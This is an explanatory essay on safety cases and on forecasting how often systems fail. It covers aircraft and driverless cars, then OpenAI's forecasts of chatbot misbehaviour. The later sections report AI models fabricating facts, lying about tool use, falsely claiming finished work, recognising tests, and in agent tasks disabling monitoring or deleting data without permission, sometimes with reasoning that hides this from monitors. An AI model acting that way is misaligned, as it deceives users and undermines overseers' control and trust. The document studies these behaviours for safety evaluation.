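The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes Haddon-Cave's verdict that the Nimrod safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". It also quotes his explanation that the people involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Even 30 years without a fire of this kind would have been weak evidence that the hazard was under control. The assumption also turned the safety work into a paperwork exercise, because analysts who already believe an aircraft is safe have little reason to look for evidence that it isn't.

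### The 737 MAX: pilots as a safeguard

Boeing had to submit safety assessments of the 737 MAX to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, although no single document was called a safety case. The assessments contained claims about how pilots would respond to a failure. Two of the aircraft crashed, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people.

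Both crashes involved MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high relative to the airflow. On each flight, one sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had rated unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and respond promptly.

In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) compared Boeing's assumptions with what the crews did. It also examined an earlier flight on which the same aircraft had the same fault and another Lion Air crew landed it safely.

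| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise an unwanted movement of the controls | Several alerts came at once, and neither accident crew immediately began the procedure for a runaway stabilizer (the tail surface that MCAS moved) |
| Pilots immediately remove the extra control forces by adjusting the stabilizer | All three crews adjusted it, but MCAS kept pushing the nose down, more than 20 times in six minutes in the Lion Air crash |
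| Trained crews follow the memorised procedure | The earlier Lion Air crew switched off the stabilizer motor, switched it on again, then off for good. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched it off, then on again shortly before the crash |

Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. But it had not simulated the sensor fault, so the test was in effect an easier emergency than the one the crews faced. On the real flights, the fault also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots.

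Boeing also had evidence against its assumption years before the crashes. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, in late 2012 one of the company's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance says pilots should react to a runaway stabilizer within four seconds. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA. One slow response can't show how often crews would fail, but if Boeing had set a four-second threshold and named someone to act on a breach, that person would have had to decide what to do about the result.

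### The FAA's estimate between the crashes

On 3 December 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unchanged. It forecast more than 15 further fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over about 30 years, among a planned fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The estimate accounted for an emergency directive the FAA had already issued, reminding pilots how to deal with the failure. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA assumed 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react within 10 seconds.

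The FAA had little evidence for that figure. Of the two Lion Air crews known to have faced the fault, one had crashed, so the FAA was relying on its directive to make later crews far more reliable. The forecast is also proportional to the assumed failure rate, so if one crew in ten failed instead of one in 100, it would rise to more than 150 crashes.

The second crash came 97 days after the estimate. The forecast of 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft in 30 years is equivalent to one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Airlines had 387 of the aircraft by then, so the fleet flew at most about 100 aircraft-years in those 97 days. At the forecast rate, the chance of a crash was about 1 percent. If gradual deliveries halved the planned fleet's total aircraft-years, the chance would be about 2 percent. One crash can't establish the true rate, but this one was strong evidence that the estimate was too low.

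The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected a software fix by July 2019. Aerospace America reports that the agency believed the directive was sufficient until then. The FAA's administrator later defended the decision at a congressional hearing. But by the FAA's own figures, the expected risk grew with every aircraft Boeing delivered. An expert panel of the National Academies later reviewed the FAA's method and made 13 recommendations for improving it, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 estimate with the panel, although that estimate had prompted the review.

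### Safety performance indicators and UL 4600

UL 4600, an American safety standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, requires the safety case to include safety performance indicators. These are measurements taken while the product is in use and compared with a threshold to decide whether a particular claim in the safety case still holds. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), the indicators are meant to reveal safeguards that looked effective during design but may not work in operation.

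Unlike an ordinary performance figure, a safety performance indicator is tied to a claim. A driverless-car company might record how often its cars brake hard. That figure becomes an indicator if the company has claimed, for example, that its cars will brake hard for nonexistent obstacles at most once in 10,000 miles, and has decided to revise the claim or the software if they exceed that rate. Such events are precursors, so they can reveal a problem before any crash.

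Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, add exposure, meaning an amount of use, to the measurement and threshold that define an indicator. Their example is software that steers a taxiing aircraft along the centre of a runway using a camera and a neural network. One safeguard is meant to switch off the neural network when it can no longer be trusted. In their invented test data, the safeguard works in 24 of 32 tests, or 75 percent. They set a threshold of at most two failures in ten taxi operations.

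Ten operations are too few for this purpose. A safeguard that still worked 75 percent of the time would breach the threshold 47 percent of the time, so the result would be weak evidence either way. With 100 operations and a threshold of 33 failures, an unchanged safeguard would give a false alarm about 3 percent of the time. If its failure rate rose from 25 to 40 percent, it would breach the threshold about nine times in ten.

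### Updating the safety case from operating data

Owners have traditionally treated a safety case as a fixed document that justifies putting a system into service. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises the reasoning behind this view, which is that if operating experience forces a change in the argument, the argument was invalid from the start. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) instead proposed linking measurements made during operation to specific parts of the argument, so that new data can prompt the owner to change the argument.

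One reason to review a safety case after the system is in use is what Denney and Pai call practical drift. Operators gradually relax safeguards to improve performance, and the lack of accidents hides the growing risk. For example, staff at a busy airport might let aircraft stray further from the centre line before switching off the taxiing software's neural network, so that aircraft spend less time on the runway. Denney and Pai insist that the operator should keep counting failures against the original requirement. If the operator also relaxed the definition of a failure, the drift would not appear in the record.

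In their example, the relaxed safeguard fails four times in the next ten operations. Adding these operations to the 32 tests gives 30 successes in 42, so the estimated reliability falls from 75 to 71 percent. They also raise the estimated chance that the runway markings are obscured from 5 to 6.7 percent. Together these changes raise the calculated probability of running off the side of the runway by about 49 percent, from 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ per operation, although the risk stays in the category "low". When the operator also delays emergency braking, the probability reaches 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is 15 times the approved level, even if no aircraft has left the runway.

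The example also shows how updating can hide a bad assumption. The safeguard failed four times in ten operations, so the markings must have been obscured at least four times. If the original 5 percent estimate were right, the chance of that would be about 1 in 1,000. But Denney and Pai give the original estimate the weight of 200 earlier observations, so the ten new ones hardly change it. A reviewer should therefore check whether the new data are plausible under the old assumption before averaging the two.

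Changing one claim in a safety case can also affect many others. If tests show that the tank's valve is unreliable, the company may have to reconsider its claims about staffing, alarm settings and how fast it can fill the tank. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes such knock-on changes as a "ripple effect", and points out that standards require owners to revise safety cases but offer little advice on how to do it. Software can trace the links between claims, but someone still has to judge whether the revised argument holds. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which applies the idea of updating safety cases during use to robots that work beside people, describes practical applications as scarce.

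### Driverless cars: enough miles to test a claim

Driverless taxis now cover enough distance for researchers to test claims about injuries directly. Waymo, which runs them in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
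|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent fewer |

Waymo also reports 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86 percent fewer with cyclists. Chance can't explain differences this large. The figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95 percent confidence interval for a count of three extends to 8.8, still 85 percent below the human figure.

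Individual cities provide weaker evidence. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars drove 8.6 million miles without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as they are had a 15 percent chance of the same record. The results also vary by type of crash. Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. A safety case that makes separate claims about these situations needs a count for each one.

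### Which human drivers to compare with

Waymo takes its human crash rates from police records in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. This matters because human crash rates vary widely by place. The rate for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix.

Police never hear about some crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to match. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's reduction would still be 74 percent, rather than 82. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

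The comparison includes drunk and distracted drivers. That suits measuring how driverless taxis change overall road danger, but some people would rather know how the taxis compare with a sober, attentive driver. If such drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average, Waymo's reduction would be 64 percent. Waymo does compare its cars with an attentive, unimpaired driver in collision-avoidance tests, but says it can't calculate such drivers' crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

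Waymo has an interest in the outcome, although it publishes the underlying data and has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Some serious injuries may be missing, because Waymo relies on police reports to identify them and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Only three serious crashes were counted, so two missing ones would lower the reduction from 95 to 91 percent, which is still large. The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

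### The missing forecast

Waymo describes these results as a check on its safety case after deployment. But it compares its crash rate with that of human drivers, not with a rate it forecast before launch. It is not clear that any driverless-car company has published such a forecast beside its later record.

A company's crash forecast can be too optimistic even if its cars crash less often than human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, 82 percent fewer than human drivers. Suppose Waymo had forecast 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, or about 136 in total. The difference would be four standard deviations, far too large to be chance. Such an error matters when the company enters a new city, because it has to rely on the same forecasting method there until it has a local record.

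The total also combines many versions of the software. Waymo judges each release separately before putting it on the road, so the evidence for a claim about the latest release covers far fewer miles. In its June 2026 update, Waymo found similar results after expanding into more complex settings such as airports, which is somewhat reassuring.

### What one accident or a clean record can show

Most safety cases allow for some accidents. If 500 plants each had the solvent tank described earlier and the company's claim were true, one tank would spill each year on average. A critic who picked that plant because of its spill, and looked at no others, would find the claim hard to believe.

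How an accident happened may be better evidence than its occurrence. If operators responded late and the valve then stuck, two failures that the company had allowed for happened together, and the argument may still be sound. If a power cut disabled both the alarm and the valve, the company was wrong to assume that the two safeguards fail independently. It would have to correct its safety case even if the number of spills across all 500 plants was within the forecast.

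Conversely, a system can have a clean record for reasons that its safety case leaves out. Perhaps the tank has never spilled because one experienced operator always watches it being filled. The top claim is true for now, but the argument for it is wrong, and the risk will rise when that operator retires. Reviewers would discover this only by checking the individual claims. They might find, for example, that the alarm has never sounded because the operator always stops the pump first.

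### Do safety cases make systems safer?

There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Waymo has both a safety case and a low crash rate, but its cars might be just as safe without the document. The Nimrod's safety case shows that an expensive one can fail to prevent an accident, but a single failure can't show how often others succeed. Prevented accidents are also hard to count because nobody can observe them.

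The effects of reforms after an accident are also hard to interpret. The Nimrod review led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator. Defence Equipment and Support, the Ministry of Defence's procurement body, credits the review with far-reaching improvements in safety and governance. But Britain changed its regulation and oversight as well as its approach to safety cases, so nobody could tell from a later fall in accidents which change was responsible.

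Writing a safety case most plausibly helps by forcing people to look for hazards and fix them. Researchers could test this if a regulator introduced a safety case requirement in stages. Suppose the regulator chose 100 of 200 similar plants at random, required safety cases there first, and counted accident precursors such as alarms that operators answered late. If each plant normally had five a year, a 20 percent reduction would mean about 400 in one group and 500 in the other. Even if chance alone produced a difference of about 30, one year of data would probably be enough to detect the effect.

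## Comparing forecast and observed misbehaviour rates of AI models

Waymo publishes its crash rates but no earlier forecast to compare them with. OpenAI has published both a forecast and later measurements for a chatbot. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 different ways, then reports how often it did. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024) had proposed that developers check how well they understand a model by predicting the results of one set of tests from another. OpenAI's forecasts cover the model's behaviour in real use, which is harder to predict than test results.

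### Replaying old conversations with a new model

What a chatbot does depends on what people ask it, so OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, starts from real requests:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
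4. A grader, which is another AI model with fixed instructions, marks each reply for each listed kind of misbehaviour. The share of marked replies is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader marks replies from real conversations with the new model.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models between August 2025 and March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. The team fixed its forecasts before seeing the outcomes only for GPT-5.4. For two earlier releases, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, it ran the simulation in retrospect. The study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business customers, the coding tool Codex and chats with file attachments, so the results describe ordinary chat.

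Using one grader throughout makes the comparison fair, but it can hide the grader's own mistakes. If the grader misses half of all lies before and after release, the forecast and the observed rate will agree, and both will be half the true rate.

This table gives the results for GPT-5.4 in incidents per 100,000 replies. GPT-5.2 was the previous model in the study.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Observed ÷ forecast |
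|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.53 |
| False claims of finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 0.92 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.73 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.20 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.74 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.55 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 20.7 |
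| Claimed real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.24 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.03 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 0.78 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.00 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.19 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 1.56 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 0.95 |
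| False claims of background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 0.69 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.68 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.54 |
| Help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.67 |
| Stated awareness of a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.81 |

The forecast was most accurate for lying about tools, such as inventing the output of a web search. The rate of this behaviour more than tripled, and the forecast was within 5 percent of the observed rate. The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the rate tripled, to about 21 times the forecast.

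### The scoring rule and the two baselines

To score a forecast, Williams and colleagues used the binomial negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were right. For a forecast rate p and K bad replies among N, the score is

−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)],

and lower is better. For calculator hacking, the observed rate was 35.2 per 100,000 replies and the forecast was 1.7. Over 100,000 replies, the forecast scores 35.2 × 10.98 + 1.7, or about 388. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have scored 332, and a perfect forecast 315.

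The researchers averaged these scores over all 20 behaviours, so the common ones affect the result most. For fabricated facts, the simulation's forecast scored about 100 points per 100,000 replies worse than GPT-5.2's rate. For extremism, its forecast was closer than GPT-5.2's rate but scored only 1.4 points better. The score also doesn't account for severity, so a developer who worries more about extremism than about fabricated facts would have to weight the behaviours differently.

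One baseline forecast was that each rate would be the same as for GPT-5.2. The other used OpenAI's older test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and covers nine kinds of disallowed content. To convert test results into forecast rates, the researchers fitted a line for each kind of content to the real rates and test failure rates of three earlier models, on logarithmic scales. Lines fitted to only three points are unreliable. For example, GPT-5.4 failed none of the test prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so the forecast was 0.7 incidents per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 11.4.

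### Three versions of the forecast

OpenAI publicly registered its forecasts and later changed them. Each p-value below is the chance of a result at least as favourable to the simulation as the one observed, if the simulation were no more accurate than the baseline.

| Version | Closer than GPT-5.2's rates | Closer than the older test |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
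| 20 April, before anyone on the team saw the outcomes | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected after the team saw the outcomes | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Only the March forecast is Class A in Lambe's terms, and it beat neither baseline at the usual 5 percent level. It seems to have been filed a day after the release, since the measurement window opened on 12 March and was supposed to open seven days after release, which implies a release on 5 March. This hardly matters, because the forecast still came before all the conversations in the window.

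By 20 April, more than three weeks after the window closed, the team had made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. In Lambe's classification, these are Class C predictions, made after the event but without knowing the results. The team could not have fitted them to the measurements, but people had been using GPT-5.4 for about six weeks, so the researchers may have heard how it was behaving.

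After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes. They had registered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the "no change" baseline look much worse than it was. When the score is recalculated, correcting this number alone turns the simulation's apparent lead over that baseline into a deficit. They had also made an error in the older test's estimates, and fixing it made that test perform better against the simulation. Both corrections weakened the results for OpenAI's own method, which makes the published record more believable. Williams and colleagues say that nobody should treat the simulation's final win over the older test as confirmatory.

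Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that rates would not change. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary for a wider audience, reports that the simulation had a clear advantage on the behaviours whose rates changed most, but leaves out the overall result.

The summary also gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, the table gives 1.47 for the simulation, and using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast does almost as well, at 1.53. The paper's correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates, on a logarithmic scale, is similarly less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are far more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates.

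### How well the simulation called large changes

OpenAI reasonably focuses on large changes, since a developer mainly wants warning of those. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the older test in 7. Only four of the 13 changes came with GPT-5.4, and of those the simulation predicted all four correctly and the older test two. The other nine come from the retrospective runs.

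Extremism accounts for much of the gap. No model failed any extremism prompt on the older test, so the test predicted no change each time, and the researchers counted this as three misses. With extremism excluded, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 large changes and the older test on 7; for changes of all sizes, the simulation was right on 17 of 24 and the older test on 16. The simulation detected changes in extremism that the older test could not, but the evidence that it is better for other content is weak.

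The simulation's forecast was closer to the observed rate than GPT-5.2's rate was for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 that changed less. Splitting the behaviours this way favours the simulation, because using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast assumes no change, so it must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group. Forecasters can't know before release which behaviours will fall into that group.

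A developer knows which forecasts differ sharply from the old model's rates. In the GPT-5.4 table, eight forecasts differ from GPT-5.2's rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was closer to the outcome for four of them, including lying about tools, and GPT-5.2's rate was closer for the other four, including calculator hacking. On this record, a forecast of a large change was a reason to investigate but not to assume the change would happen.

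### Whether the forecasts were too optimistic

Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 12 were too low, 7 were too high and 1 matched the observed rate. The geometric mean of the model factors (observed rate divided by forecast) is 1.48, so on average the model misbehaved about one and a half times as often as forecast. Excluding calculator hacking, the mean is 1.29.

The evidence for a general bias is weak. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would occur 36 percent of the time. Using the sizes of the errors gives a 95 percent interval for the mean of 1.02 to 2.14, which only just excludes 1. This calculation also assumes that the 20 errors are independent, although they all came from the same simulator and concern the same model.

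In the retrospective runs, which covered nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, 18 forecasts were too low and 8 too high. The harassment forecasts were too low every time, by factors of 1.82, 1.92 and 1.74. If OpenAI had multiplied its GPT-5.4 harassment forecast by the average of the first two factors, as an engineer would correct a settlement forecast, it would have predicted 68 per 100,000, close to the observed 63.4. For violent wrongdoing, the earlier factors were 1.4 and 4.0, so the same correction would have more than doubled a forecast that was exactly right.

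### Imperfect simulation or changed usage

A forecast of this kind can be wrong because the simulator differs from the real ChatGPT or because people start asking for different things. Williams and colleagues separated these two errors much as hydrologists do when they rerun an old groundwater model with the actual pumping. They took people's conversations with GPT-5.4 from after its release and had GPT-5.4 write the final replies again in the simulator. Any difference between the rerun's misbehaviour rate and the observed rate comes from the simulator, while any difference between the rerun's rate and the original forecast comes from the change in conversations. As in the Blue River forecast, the two errors can partly cancel.

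The simulator caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, and say they have since fixed this.

Usage mattered less, but these releases were similar products, and a model with new tools could attract kinds of requests that old conversations don't contain. Misbehaviour rates also typically varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, so it may be better to sample only the most recent conversations. This advice is tentative because some of the variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions.

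A developer can estimate the simulator's error before release by simulating the old model, whose real rates are known. For harassment, the simulation of GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 per 100,000, while the observed rate was 56.0. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast in the same proportion raises it from 36.5 to 54, much closer to the observed 63.4. But across the nine kinds of disallowed content, this adjustment improves four forecasts, worsens four and leaves one unchanged, apparently because the simulator's error varied from one model to the next.

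### Looking for misbehaviour that nobody had listed

The 20 behaviours were already on OpenAI's list, so these forecasts could not reveal a new one. The audit in step 3 was meant to do that. The researchers had predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour (misbehaviour such as deceiving the user) would occur in more than about 0.003 percent of GPT-5.4's replies. Their audit of the real conversations found none.

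The threshold comes from the sample size. A behaviour that occurs in 0.00286 percent of replies would appear about 20 times in 700,000, with a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If at most ten new behaviours occur at or above that rate, the chance that any of them appears fewer than ten times is at most 5 percent.

This calculation assumes that the audit detects everything that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is the case of calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers report that an audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 would have found it before release, but they already knew about it by then, and it was unusually common. An audit could find calculator hacking and still miss a subtle form of deception.

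### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. To find out how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from real use or from tests. They also had monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. One looked for statements that the model was being tested for misbehaviour, and another looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model.

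| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | States that it is being tested | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a better score) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

Ordinary tests are easy to spot, often because of their format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file with a standard name. This does not show that the model changed its behaviour whenever it could have spotted a test. In about a quarter of the tests for scheming, the model wrote that it was being tested, though it may have noticed in others without writing so.

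The simulated conversations look much more like real ones, though all three rates are slightly lower than in real use. A reply in the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests the rates are lower because models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and such surprises happen more often in real use.

### Using public conversations instead

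Because only OpenAI can sample its private conversations, the researchers repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had received free access to older ChatGPT models in exchange for sharing their chats. With 100,000 of these conversations, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given way, they were right 63.9 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing.

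In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested five models on 19 behaviours. They found that 95 percent of the estimates based on WildChat, a public chat dataset, were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This is accurate enough to separate common misbehaviour from rare, but not to detect a doubling in the rate. Six behaviours related to tools and longer tasks, including calculator hacking and fabricated facts, had errors about 37 times larger than the rest. WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the real rate, but two thirds of them contain at most two user messages, so they seldom lead to long tasks.

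Outsiders also can't usually read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic testing tool that uses invented scenarios, and the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This agreement doesn't confirm any forecast for the other companies' models, because nobody compared those results with real usage. It may only mean that models with more ordinary faults score worse on both tests. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models.

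### Agents that use tools

A coding agent may call hundreds of tools in one task, and the results depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore used a second model to simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding tasks by its employees. The second model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only versions of network services.

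A judge, also an AI model, then saw a real and a simulated version of each task and had to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6 percent of the time without these aids and 49.5 percent of the time with them, almost the 50 percent expected from guessing. This shows that the simulation looks realistic to one judge, which is a weaker result than an accurate forecast of how often agents misbehave.

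### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI now includes such forecasts in some of its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In April, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 56 of every 100,000 replies would break the harassment policy. OpenAI called the method experimental and warned that its biases are sometimes significant. It also suspected that the software that removes personal details from conversations was causing the grader to wrongly flag facts as fabricated.

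In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that nobody could fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts, because the company had changed its simulation too much since making them. The new harassment forecast, for GPT-5.6 Sol, was 8.6 per 100,000. The system card found no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of the drop from 56 probably comes from changes in the measurement. Archiving the April simulator and grader could have kept the earlier forecasts checkable.

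The July document forecasts two checkable changes, a 40 percent rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of about 40 percent in harmful mental-health responses. Both forecasts come from comparing a simulation of the new model with one of the old, which cancels out any constant bias. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2. But OpenAI tested each category at the 10 percent significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so one of the two forecast changes could easily be due to chance. A check would also have to use conversations with the July version. Only about four weeks of these are available, because OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with an updated model in ordinary ChatGPT chats on 6 August.

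The update also illustrates why a hard test is a poor forecast of everyday rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August versions, reports that simulated conversations designed to provoke bad responses about self-harm did so in 9.9 percent of cases, up from 3.3 percent for the previous default model. OpenAI saw no such increase in online experiments. Either the test exaggerates a difference that seldom matters in practice, or the experiments were too small to detect it. OpenAI said it would investigate.

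For coding agents, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without permission, in 34 tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but two other findings make it hard to interpret.

First, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol when every task where either model showed such awareness was excluded, but this is reassuring only if the models state their suspicions in their reasoning. Second, the monitor relied on the models' chains of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra's reveal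 less about its misbehaviour than Sol's. Some of the drop in flags may therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitor could no longer detect.

### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. By the 3/n rule, even a million simulated replies without a failure would rule out only rates above about three in a million. A chatbot that answers billions of messages could still fail thousands of times without exceeding that rate.

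One remedy is to sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for it afterwards. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about explosives. A developer could include 100 times as many of these as a random sample would, and divide the number of failures among them by 100 when estimating the overall rate. This works only for risks that someone has thought of. It also requires provoking many severe failures, which may itself be dangerous.

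Jones, Tong and colleagues proposed another method in 2025, in *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*. Instead of waiting for a failure, the evaluator calculates how likely the model is to fail on each test prompt and extrapolates from the riskiest ones. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain the method and test it. If p is the probability that the model gives a harmful reply to a prompt, one suitable risk score is −ln(−ln p). Let S(τ) be the share of prompts that score above τ. The method assumes that among the highest scores

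ln S(τ) ≈ aτ + b,

so that a plot of ln S against the score is a straight line. The evaluator fits the line to perhaps the ten highest scores and extends it.

As an invented example, suppose an evaluator tests 999 prompts. The method treats the riskiest as a one-in-1,000 prompt and the tenth riskiest as a one-in-100 prompt. Suppose the model gives a harmful reply to the tenth riskiest with probability 0.0001, a score of −2.22, and to the riskiest with probability 0.001, a score of −1.93. A prompt that is ten times rarer therefore scores about 0.29 higher. Extending the line by three more tenfold steps, to a one-in-a-million prompt, gives a score of −1.07, or a probability of about 5 percent. The evaluator would forecast that the riskiest prompt in a million makes the model fail about one time in 20, although no tested prompt did so more than one time in 1,000.

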